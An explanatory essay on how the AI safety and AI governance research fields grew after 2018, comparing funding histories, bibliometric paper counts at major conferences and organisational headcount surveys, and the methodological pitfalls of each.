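# How fast AI safety and AI governance research grew after 2018, and how to measure it

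## What counts as the field, and how large it was in 2018

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially advanced ones. It includes work on misalignment (systems that pursue goals their builders did not intend), on preventing misuse of powerful models, and on ways to test and understand what a model will do. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions, policies and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) assigns the technical questions of how to build AI to safety, and the institutions and contexts around it to governance. Some writers instead classify governance as "non-technical AI safety", so different counts can put the same person in different fields.

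AI safety and AI governance are mission-founded fields, meaning that people created them to avert a harm or reach a practical goal. Most sciences, such as geology, start from a class of phenomena to explain. The boundaries of a mission-founded field are harder to define, because work on many subjects might serve the mission, including work by people who have never heard of it.

In 2018 both fields were tiny. Perhaps a few dozen people worked full time on the technical problems, and fewer on governance.

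### Why a funder wanted to measure growth

The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was deliberately trying to grow these fields. Karnofsky explained its reasoning in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the near-term goal was to increase the number of people, especially those with technical backgrounds, who were thinking about how to reduce the risks. A larger field might be useful later even if the particular projects came to nothing. Karnofsky's plans included "pipeline building", such as fellowships, and a search for past cases in which philanthropists had helped technical fields grow.

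A year later Daniel Dewey, the program officer in charge of this area, called the strategy field building, meaning spending intended to enlarge or improve a research field rather than answer one research question. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) asked the audience to imagine two worlds. In one, AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution arrives largely by surprise, and few people have spent their careers on its dangers. In the other, professionals have worked on those dangers for years and criticised each other's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were much more likely in the second.

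Dewey wanted to track the field's growth to tell which interventions were making a difference. Someone who wants to change the long-run course of civilisation cannot run the experiment several times to see which intervention works, but a funder can at least watch the field's growth in the meantime. Dewey conceded that growing the field might turn out to be the wrong strategy.

Dewey wanted the fields to improve in quality as well as size, but size is much easier to measure. A funder that pays for PhD students will probably increase their number. Counting them is still useful, because the funder could find out that its grants had produced no researchers, but a rising count does not show whether the risk has fallen.

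Dewey was more confident about how to build the technical field than the governance field. University machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, but professors, students and workshops each depended on the others and had to be put in place together. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, and it hoped to offer a PhD fellowship that autumn. Dewey said the funder was not really sure how to build the governance field, which people then often called "AI strategy". The field seemed to need knowledge of geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and no academic discipline already combined the three.

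### Three ways to draw the boundary

Anyone who wants to track a field needs a rule for who is in it. Researchers have used three, often in combination.

One way to define the field is by organisation. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists the groups working on AI safety and estimates the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, enquiries, publications and LinkedIn. It counts in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time researchers count as one. Researchers can also select papers this way. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety, so it adds the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection of papers.

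A list of organisations is easy to update, but it misses anyone who works elsewhere, and it is hard to decide which staff to count at organisations with mixed purposes. McAleese first estimated that there were about 93 non-technical researchers. A commenter removed staff who did other things and arrived at about 55, and McAleese settled on 86.

A second rule counts people who label their own work AI safety or AI governance. McAleese used it as a supplement and found about 45 researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance", only about 8 of whom worked outside the listed organisations.

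If a label's reputation improves, people may begin to admit to an interest they already had, or rename work they were already doing, and a count by label will then rise. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), Dafoe passed on a story about a PhD student and supervisor who ran into each other at an early conference in Puerto Rico. Neither had known that the other was interested in AI safety. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". It has since become fashionable with students.

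The third rule goes by a paper's topic, whatever its authors' affiliations or self-descriptions. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that matched at least one, and had a language model check that each belonged. A paper's score was its safety matches divided by all its matches, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. Of 6,442 papers, 2,874 were pure safety and 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also scored each author by that author's papers.

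Keywords can mislead because "alignment", for example, may refer to human values or to lining up two images. For that reason, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to assign each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva and Oduro supplied this definition themselves rather than having the model discover it, and they call it their main design decision.

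A university researcher who studies robustness but never uses the word "safety" is a hard case for these rules. She works on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an AI system err, such as a slightly altered photograph.

The organisation rule excludes her unless she is on somebody's list of individuals, and the label rule excludes her too. Under the topic rule, the answer depends on whose definition is used. Silva and Oduro put robustness of narrow or deployed models in a separate class, together with explanation and uncertainty, so her papers on photographs do not count as safety. But their safety class includes attacks on highly capable systems, so if she moves from image classifiers to large language models, her papers may start to count even though her methods and vocabulary have hardly changed. By Silva and Oduro's account, Roytburg and Miller's safety class includes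 robustness, so her papers would probably count from the start.

The people who wanted the field to grow considered her subject relevant. Dafoe's 2018 agenda put reliability, including under adversarial attack, first among the properties safe systems should have. Dewey illustrated misalignment with an adversarial picture of a panda, but warned that such fragility was only part of the problem. It is therefore defensible to leave her out of a count of people who share the mission, but much less so to leave her work out of a count of research that might help it.

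Two terms cover most of this variation. A Narrow count includes only work on misalignment, catastrophic misuse and the safety of frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. A Broad count adds robustness, fairness, explainability and similar work on ordinary AI systems, and can be much larger. *The state of global AI safety research*, a Broad count by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, including clusters on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Silva and Oduro's Narrow count found 2,182 papers from 2020 to 2025. Some of the difference also comes from the sources searched, since ETO used a general research database and Silva and Oduro used the proceedings of ten conferences.

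The choice of definition is political as well as technical. Silva and Oduro adopt the narrow definition in order to criticise it, because AI companies act on it and because, in their view, it determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias.

### The arithmetic of growth

Growth figures in this subject come over different spans of years, and it helps to put them on one scale. The annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that would turn the first figure into the last:

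annual growth rate = (end / start)^(1/years) − 1

The doubling time follows from it, where ln is the natural logarithm:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + annual growth rate)

Suppose a set of conferences accepts 1,000 papers in one year, 10 of them on safety, and four years later accepts 4,000, 80 of them on safety. The count of safety papers has grown eightfold, which is an annual growth rate of 8^(1/4) − 1, or about 68%, and a doubling time of 1.33 years. But the total number of papers has grown fourfold, so safety's share of all papers has only doubled, from 1% to 2%, or about 19% growth a year. The count is the right figure for judging how much safety research there is to read, and the share is the right one for judging whether AI researchers have turned towards safety.

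The formula uses only the first and last figures, so it doesn't reflect what happened between them, and an error in a small starting figure greatly distorts the result. Estimates of the field's size before 2018 are small and rough.

### AI safety up to 2018

The best early figures are for funding. Sebastian Farquhar compiled them in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts. They cover organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss) from machine superintelligence. Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out, and estimated what fraction to count for organisations with only a partial focus. He excluded near-term AI policy, and work on verification, auditing or transparency done for other reasons. This is a Narrow count,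 based mostly on how projects were labelled.

On this definition, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did almost all the work in 2014. Together they spent $1.75 million. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015, mainly because MIRI grew and industry researchers joined the field. In 2016 it reached about $6.6 million, and more than 50 organisations had an explicit programme. Grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for many of the smaller ones. Over the two years, spending grew by about 94% a year.

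Farquhar warned that spending had probably grown faster than the amount of work. The industry figures assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, and several key people had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. When a lightly funded researcher made that move, the spending recorded for them would rise about tenfold, even though the number of researchers stayed the same.

At the end of 2016, MIRI, the largest group, had 7 research fellows. DeepMind probably had 3 to 4 FTE on safety, most of them very recent arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. The groups with identifiable teams therefore had roughly a dozen researchers, not counting academics on grants. Farquhar got the industry numbers from conversations and hearsay, and the companies had not confirmed them.

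The usual figure for 2017 is about 30 technical researchers. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave it in a 2022 Twitter thread, and McAleese's post repeats it. It fits reasonably well with a dozen people in named teams plus scattered academics, but it is a round number that Todd recalled five years later, without a list of names to support it. The uncertainty affects any growth rate calculated from it. McAleese's later *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 technical FTE. Growth from 30 to 600 in eight years is 45% a year, but only 33% if the true starting figure was 60.

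In 2018 Dafoe could still list the places doing technical safety work in one sentence: DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, "and elsewhere". New funding was small by later standards. Farquhar had worried that a round of academic grants ending in 2018 might leave a gap, and the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records a second round of $2 million for ten projects around the world.

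### AI governance in 2018

AI governance was less developed than AI safety. At the end of 2016, Farquhar could find only one large centre for AI strategy, at the Future of Humanity Institute, and a few groups that were just forming on little or no pay, including a Global Politics of AI team at Yale. Strategy budgets had grown by about 20% that year, while the field's total budget doubled. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe reported that several people at a conference in Asilomar, California, had said AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier. He thought governance lagged because AI researchers had noticed the problem first, and social scientists and policymakers were further from it.

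Dafoe's group at Oxford, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, was the main one devoted to the subject. Its size also depends on who is counted. Dafoe told the interviewers that "almost a dozen" people there were working on governance, while GovAI's annual report (2018) lists a core team of 5 full-time researchers, 1.5 FTE of project management and a network of affiliates. The report lists more than ten pieces of research for the year, including a study of China's AI strategy and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of security threats. Funding was growing faster than staff. Open Philanthropy had recently awarded £13.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole.

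In August 2018 Dafoe published the research agenda, which GovAI called the most comprehensive attempt so far to map the field's problems. The first of its three parts covers the technical landscape, meaning how fast AI might progress and how hard it will be to make safe. The second covers AI politics, the contest among firms, governments and publics. The third, "ideal governance", covers the institutions people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe concentrates on extreme risks and calls scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible".

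That judgment holds only on a narrow definition. A Broad count of AI governance in 2018 would have included much more than one small team in Oxford. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018), the third in an annual series, dealt with the harms of AI systems then in use and made ten recommendations for governments, researchers and industry. Two academic conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, AIES and FAccT, also began in 2018. At Cambridge, CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* describes staff helping to run a track on trust in AI at a United Nations summit.

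In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Georgetown University announced the center in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. The grant averages $11 million a year, well above Farquhar's figure for the entire AI safety field in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) says the grant was meant to give policymakers well-informed advice, from a team led by Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence community's research agency. The funder also noted that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to regulation too early.

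CSET is hard to count for the same reason the robustness researcher is. It studied security and emerging technology in general, with AI as its first focus, and much of its work had little to do with extreme risks. When McAleese counted its staff in 2022, it seemed to have about 5 core researchers and another 20 to 30 people around them. McAleese entered 10, and a commenter replied that well under 10 of them focused on safety.

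## Counting published AI safety papers

Papers are easier to count than staff. Conferences and databases keep a permanent record of each paper, usually with a title, a date and an abstract, so researchers can count papers from years when nobody was keeping track. Anyone who disagrees with the definition of AI safety used in a count can repeat it with another. Researchers call such counts bibliometric.

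In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early Broad count of published papers. They searched Scopus, a commercial index of journals and conference papers, for work published from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015. Interpretability and explanation accounted for more of the growth than any other topic, decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common techniques, and hardly any papers on AI policy were published before 2018. Their data end before the fastest growth began, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have had to make the same choices about what to count.

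### How a bibliometric count works

The first step is to choose a corpus, the set of papers to search. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used 106,622 papers from 13 conferences because the leading computer science conferences carry about as much weight as good journals and open databases index their proceedings well. Roytburg and Miller also used only conference papers. They excluded preprints, papers posted online before peer review, partly because many later appear at a conference and might be counted twice.

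A scholarly database covers far more papers, but its records are messier. The database behind ETO's figures merges five sources and holds more than 280 million articles from all disciplines. According to ETO's *Documentation*, about half of the articles have no abstract, and recent years are incomplete because the sources take time to add new papers.

The next step is to choose a rule for picking out the safety papers. Juric and colleagues used keywords and adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. The alternative is a classifier, a program that sorts papers using examples or a definition. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared the two approaches for AI papers in general. A model trained on expert labels did much better than keywords on English text, though CSET recommended keywords for Chinese text.

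To build ETO's safety classifier, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them based on particular words, venues or dates, and used them to put rough labels on thousands more articles. Finally, they trained a simple statistical model on the rough labels. A researcher can now avoid most of this labour by writing out a definition and having a language model apply it to every abstract.

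Any such rule makes mistakes, and two figures describe them. Precision is the percentage of the papers it flags that really are about safety. Recall is the percentage of the real safety papers that it flags. Together they give a correction:

true number ≈ number flagged × precision / recall

ETO measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so false alarms only slightly outnumber missed articles. If the classifier does as well on the whole database as it did on the test articles, 45,000 flagged articles would mean about 41,000 safety articles. But ETO took some of its hand-labelled articles from conferences and workshops with a safety theme, where relevant papers are common. The same rate of false alarms lowers precision more where relevant papers are rare. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 AI papers are about safety, and a classifier finds 80% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It will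 flag 1,600 papers correctly and 980 wrongly, a precision of 62%.

People disagree as well. When two people independently labelled the same 256 articles for ETO, they agreed on 75% of them.

A steady error in counting papers has little effect on measured growth. For example, a classifier that overcounts by a fifth every year still gives the right growth rate. Errors that change over time, for instance because authors change their vocabulary, can distort it.

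The last step is to divide by all the papers in the same corpus, which gives safety's share.

### Narrow counts at the leading conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a tracker published in 2026, has the longest yearly series. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers frontier systems and misalignment, so this is a Narrow count.

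| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew by 109% a year. The number of all accepted papers grew by 29% a year, so safety's share of the total grew by 62% a year. The growth rate for safety papers is sensitive to the 2019 count, which was only nine. If the model missed another nine that year, the rate falls to 86%. Measured from 2020, when there were 26 safety papers, the rate is 96%.

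The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, so the total of 999 is not comparable with the 744 of the year before. The share of safety papers is roughly comparable, because it is similar at all three conferences. It rose steadily, by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026, although its percentage growth has slowed a great deal since 2024.

Silva and Oduro also used a narrow definition in their November 2026 study. They searched 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences: the same three, a fourth general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. They found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, an average growth rate of 107% a year. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total, and this share grew by an average of 67% a year.

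The two series are very similar. Each supports the other's corpus, since the two teams arrived at identical totals for the three shared conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The classifications are much less independent. Both teams used DeepSeek models, had them read only titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into almost the same four classes. The three shared conferences also supply 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus. If DeepSeek models systematically misclassify safety research, both series will contain the error.

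Silva and Oduro labeled papers in two stages. The first was lenient and kept anything that might be about safety or ethics. The second removed papers that treated that concern as a side note. To check the labels, they reran both stages on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers at the first stage and 85% at the second. Because most papers passed the second stage, the models would often have agreed there by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first stage and only 0.46 for the second. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 second-stage disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. Nobody reviewed the papers on which both models agreed, so any errors the models share remain.

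The second stage greatly increases the measured growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that it lowered the share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year, and conclude that the lenient first stage did not create the upward trend. The share does rise with or without the second stage, but by very different amounts. A constant gap in percentage points implies that the first-stage share rose fourfold, from roughly 2% in 2020 to 8% in 2025, while the final share rose thirteenfold. The number of papers passing the first stage would have grown by about 60% a year, compared with 107% for the number passing both stages.

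The second stage must therefore have removed about three quarters of the candidates from 2020 but only about a fifth of those from 2025. Silva and Oduro attribute this to safety research becoming "more committed" as it grew, which may well be true. If so, papers with safety as a main aim doubled every year, while the wider group that at least touched on safety grew at a little over half that rate.

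### The broad count

ETO's definition covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects. ETO's *How we define AI safety* lists robustness, explanation, unwanted bias, testing and human oversight alongside alignment. ETO normally leaves out research agendas, and articles on public policy are less likely to qualify. Its count therefore omits some work that people in the field consider central, and some papers in a Narrow count do not appear in it.

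On this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312%, to 4.12 times its starting level. That is growth of 33% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. Safety made up about 2% of all AI research.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a newer release that covers 2019 to 2024. Its tables give figures by country, from which world totals can be estimated. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from organisations in the United States, or 21% of the world's output, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's matching page for all AI research lists 459,932 articles from China, or 25%, which implies about 1.84 million. AI safety would then make up about 3% of all AI articles.

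The rise from 2% to 3% may not be entirely real. In the previous release, American organisations had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. American output was growing, so moving the window forward by a year should have raised that number, but it fell to 11,829. ETO had improved its data on authors' affiliations between the two releases, so comparing releases is not a safe way to calculate growth.

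Growth in the new release varies widely by country. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of articles rose by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. AI research as a whole also grew faster in China and India than in the United States, but that accounts for only part of the difference. Safety's share of AI research rose by about a quarter in the United States, doubled in China and rose fivefold in India.

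The annual growth rates from the different counts are as follows.

| Count | Years | Safety papers | All AI papers in the corpus | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker (Narrow) | 2019–2025 | 109% | 29% | 62% |
| Tracker (Narrow) | 2020–2025 | 96% | 27% | 54% |
| Silva and Oduro (Narrow) | 2020–2025 | 107% | 24% | 67% |
| ETO (Broad) | 2017–2022 | 33% | over 15% | under 16% |

The last row combines ETO's earlier safety figures with ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same five years.

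### Why the totals are so far apart

ETO's newest total is about 26 times the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro found, though the two counts cover nearly the same years. The totals differ because ETO searched about 26 times as many papers. Definitions don't explain the gap, since safety papers make up almost the same share of each corpus, about 3% of ETO's and 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's.

The equal shares are something of a coincidence. ETO's wider definition raises its share, but its corpus presumably lowers it, because it includes a lot of applied work (about a tenth of AI articles concern medicine) that isn't about AI safety.

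Silva and Oduro isolated the effect of the definition by comparing labels for 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. Roytburg and Miller had called 1,882 of them safety research, using a definition that included robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro's first stage put only 27% of those 1,882 in its safety class. It put 31% in reliability and explanation, 10% in ethics, and 32% in general machine learning, often because the paper used a safety word in another sense. The two teams agreed much more about ethics, where 81% of papers kept their label.

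### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Both narrow series more than tripled in 2024, the tracker's from 101 to 370 papers and Silva and Oduro's from 160 to 580. The conferences did not grow nearly enough to explain this, since the total number of accepted papers in the tracker rose by 35%. Safety's share of those papers rose from 1.5% to 4.2%.

The timing fits the spread of chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and work on a 2024 conference paper was usually under way in 2023. Large language models gave researchers in many fields something new to study. ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on them from 2019 to 2024, with annual output up 886%. Silva and Oduro found that the content of safety research changed too. In 2020 more than half of safety papers were about understanding how models work, but by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them,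 through red-teaming (deliberately provoking bad behaviour), alignment training and safeguards.

A different kind of corpus points to the same date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies relevant to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The studies come from journals, conferences and preprints in roughly equal numbers. Few appeared before 2020, growth was modest from 2021 to 2023, and the number rose sharply from 2024. The sample is small and the topic narrow, but the result doesn't depend on the three big conferences or a DeepSeek classifier.

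### Old topics under a new name

Some of the growth may come from researchers relabelling their existing work as "safety" once the word helped attract readers or funding. The word has also broadened in public use to include problems such as bias as well as existential risk, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

Asking a model about a paper's main subject gives some protection against counting papers just because they use the word "safety". But the model is given only the title and abstract, where authors choose how to present their work.

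The definition can also start to count a researcher's papers as safety research without any change in their vocabulary, for example when a robustness researcher switches from image classifiers to language models. Silva and Oduro's figures allow a rough test of how much this matters. Topic groups concerned with attacking, constraining and testing models made up 18% of safety papers in 2020 and 60% in 2025. The remaining papers still grew from about 28 to about 510, or 79% a year. This is a severe test because it excludes a lot of work that was really new, yet most of the growth rate remains.

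Safety research also does not seem to have grown by absorbing ethics research. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and their share of all papers did not fall.

Interpretability is harder to judge. It accounts for 761 of the 2,182 papers, more than any other topic, and it borders on the much older field of explainable AI. Silva and Oduro count research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if it studies only toy models. A paper can therefore count even if its author wasn't thinking about dangerous AI. The best test would be whether the reliability class shrank as the safety class grew.

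ETO's series is too large to show how many of the papers Silva and Oduro counted are relabelled work. It covers robustness, explanation and alignment, so changing a paper's label from one of these to another doesn't affect its total. If output grew smoothly, ETO's figures imply about 3,300 articles in 2018 and 13,600 in 2023, the year in which Silva and Oduro found 160. ETO's growth rate would look the same whether all of those 160 were relabelled work or none were.

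### Work that never reaches a conference

Safety researchers publish a lot outside the proceedings. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that much of the interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, and that MIRI had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research. The tracker's makers also say that their count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts.

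As a result, some subjects barely appear in the count. Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, and the tracker lists nine papers on it over eight years. It lists five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Silva and Oduro count 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together, 1.3% of their total, and conclude that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field hardly feature in its research. That conclusion is fair for the main conference proceedings but not for the whole field, because the corpus excludes reports by companies and non-profits.

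Conference counts exaggerate growth if people who once wrote forum posts now submit papers. They understate it if companies keep more of their findings private, or if researchers stop at a preprint because the subject moves too fast for peer review. Preprints would be the best supplement, but their volume is a problem. The maker of *The Guardrail*, a website that collects AI safety preprints every day, called the volume "overwhelming" and uses a language model to sort them.

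### Chinese research

ETO's figures omit articles published only in Chinese, and its database lacks many journals based in China. Among the articles it covers, organisations in China contributed 12% of safety articles and 25% of all AI articles from 2019 to 2024. If Chinese researchers are more likely to publish in Chinese when they write about safety than when they write about other AI topics, that could explain some of the gap, but ETO's data cannot show whether they are.

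Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, has kept its own narrow count of "frontier AI safety" papers by Chinese groups. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) gives an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months and names 11 key research groups. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. That edition counts about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, and 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

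Growing from 15 papers a month to 57 in a little over two years is an increase of about 80% a year. This rate is rough because it compares a six-month average with a single month, and monthly counts may fluctuate. Still, it is closer to the growth rates from the narrow conference counts than to the rate from ETO's broad count.

Adding Concordia AI's papers to the other totals would count some of them twice. Concordia AI counts papers by who did the research, in any language, and many Chinese groups publish in English at the conferences the tracker covers. Its figures are more useful as a check on scale. Fifty-seven papers a month is nearly 700 a year, more than half of what Silva and Oduro found for the entire world in 2025. Even allowing for growth between the two counts, this suggests that the ten conferences capture only part of the research, in China and probably elsewhere.

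### Papers written with AI help

Researchers now use language models to find related work, write code and edit text, which may have raised the number of papers a person can produce. Silva and Oduro acknowledge using Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, edit their text and help review their code. If AI help lets everyone write more papers, a rising count of papers no longer implies a similar rise in the number of researchers or in research effort.

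Extra papers produced with AI help will enter the count despite peer review. According to the tracker's makers, the three conferences have kept accepting between 20% and 30% of submissions, so when submissions double, acceptances roughly double too.

The conferences' overall growth is compatible with such an effect but does not establish it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading venues in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so rapid expansion began long before chatbots could help with a paper. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers a slightly different set of five venues, finds that growth was moderate until 2021 and fastest from 2023 to 2025. It lists easier publishing, investment and the arrival of more researchers as possible reasons, but does not try to separate their effects.

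The tracker's totals allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. The total number of accepted papers grew by 23% a year from 2019 to 2022 and by 35% a year from 2022 to 2025. If AI help caused all of this acceleration, the conferences would have accepted about 9,250 papers in 2025 without it, instead of 12,249. Reducing the safety papers in the same proportion leaves about 560 instead of 744, still nearly twelve times the 48 of 2022. AI help could therefore account for most of the rise in safety papers only if it had increased them far more than other papers.

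AI help might favour safety papers a little. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study rely on automated metrics, and only about 1% study people. Work that uses automated metrics is easier to speed up with AI than interviews or fieldwork, so AI help could widen the gap between safety and ethics, where such metrics are less common. It is less clear that safety would gain on the rest of machine learning, which also relies largely on automated tests.

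The problem is more serious for 2026. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025 and 11,979 in 2026, an increase of 70%, compared with 44% the year before. If safety papers made up the same share of those two conferences in 2025 as of all three, their number there rose from about 430 to 999, a factor of 2.3. The conferences' growth accounts for a factor of 1.7, and safety's larger share for a factor of just under 1.4. Any inflation that affects all papers equally is in the first factor, so the share is now a much more reliable measure of safety's progress than the count.

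## Counting the people who work on AI safety

AI-assisted papers do not inflate a count of the people who work on AI safety. The usual way to count them is an organisational estimate, which adds up the full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff at every known organisation in the field.

Stephen McAleese surveyed the number of people working on AI safety in 2022 and again in 2025. Both surveys are Narrow counts, though the second also includes some companies that sell AI security. McAleese counted governance and policy staff separately from technical researchers, and the figures below cover only technical researchers.

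### Two surveys, three years apart

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese trusted staff pages most, then enquiries, then publications and finally LinkedIn. For publications, McAleese counted the different authors who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, and did the same for safety papers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

McAleese gave a best guess and a 95% range for each organisation. For DeepMind, the best guess was 20 researchers and the range was 5 to 60. The best guesses add up to 277 technical FTE, which McAleese rounded to 300. McAleese used the sums of the low and high figures, 99 and 558, as the range for the total.

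That range is wider than it needs to be, because the true total could be 558 only if all 22 guesses were too low by the maximum amount. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This gives a range of about 200 to 375. Neither range allows for organisations that McAleese had not heard of.

The largest entry, at 80 people, covered independent researchers, graduate students, participants in training programmes and others who posted on the Alignment Forum but worked at none of the listed organisations. McAleese had at first counted forum authors more loosely. After a reader pointed out that several of the most prominent already appeared under their employers, McAleese looked up every author from the previous six months.

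80,000 Hours arrived at a similar total. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people...* (2023) puts the number of people working directly on AI safety at about 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About 300 of them did technical research.

By September 2025 the total had doubled. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 604 technical FTE at 67 active organisations. An uncorrected version gives 620 at 68 because it lists Apart Research twice. The largest entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the model-testing organisation METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. More than half of the organisations have five researchers or fewer.

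McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The 2025 survey has no error ranges, and McAleese described the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess.

### How back-dating hides growth

In the 2025 survey, McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTE had grown by 21% a year and the number of organisations by 24%. Without a survey for each year, McAleese estimated the totals from each organisation's starting year and approximate size in 2025, assuming that its size had never changed.

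An organisation that started with one researcher in 2016 and hired one more every year would have 10 in 2025, a growth rate of 29% a year. In McAleese's series, it would have 10 researchers every year from 2016 to 2025. Such a total can rise only when a new organisation opens, so the 21% mainly reflects how fast people founded organisations and leaves out hiring within them.

The effect on the early years is large. DeepMind probably had three or four safety researchers at the end of 2016, but the series has 30 there in every year from 2010. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide were working on existential risk from AI that year, while the series has about 50. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the overcount to the assumption of constant size.

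The 2022 survey had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its current size, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year. This assumption can cause the opposite error, making recent growth look too fast. If an organisation hires ten people in its first year and then stops, the assumption spreads those hires over its whole life.

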